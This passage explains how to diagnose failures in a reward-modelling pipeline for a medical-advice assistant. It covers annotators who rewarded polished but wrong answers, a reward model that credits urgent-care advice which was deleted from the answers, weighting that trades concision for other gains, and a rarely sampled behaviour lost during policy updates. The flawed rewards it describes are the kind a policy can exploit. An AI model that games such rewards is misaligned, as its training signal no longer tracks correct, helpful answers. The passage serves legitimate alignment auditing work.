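On held-out answers, the reward model's correctness scores agree well with the original annotators' labels but not with fact-checkers' judgments, because the annotators marked many polished but wrong answers as correct. Fitting the reward model more closely to those labels would only reproduce the annotators' mistakes more faithfully, so the developer needs new labels from people who check facts.

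In the urgent-care case, the annotators' labels are accurate and the fault is in the reward model. When the developer deletes the urgent-care advice from 100 answers and scores them again, the reward model still gives 45 of them credit for it. It needs training examples in which an answer mentions serious symptoms but never says what to do about them.

The loss of concision came from aggregation. The reward model measured the loss almost correctly. Applying the same weighted sum to the independent ratings still gives a small gain, because at these weights a 20-point gain in urgent-care advice exactly offsets a 30-point loss in concision. If the developer finds that trade unacceptable, more accurate scores won't prevent it. The reward needs a higher weight on concision or a limit on how far concision can fall.

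The feedback on asking about other medicines is lost in the policy update. The labels and scores are accurate, and the summed reward favours asking, but the policy asks in only 2% of answers. With eight rollouts per prompt, the chance that none includes the question is $0.98^8$, or about 85%, and the training logs show that the criterion was inactive in about that share of groups. The developer could add the criterion to some training prompts, as *RuACT* does, so that the policy has successful answers to learn from.

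Nobody rated whether responses gave irrelevant advice, so the later steps had no ratings of it to preserve. The developer can add this attribute to the annotation guidelines or the reward, then choose a different attribute to leave out of the reward and check in the next audit.
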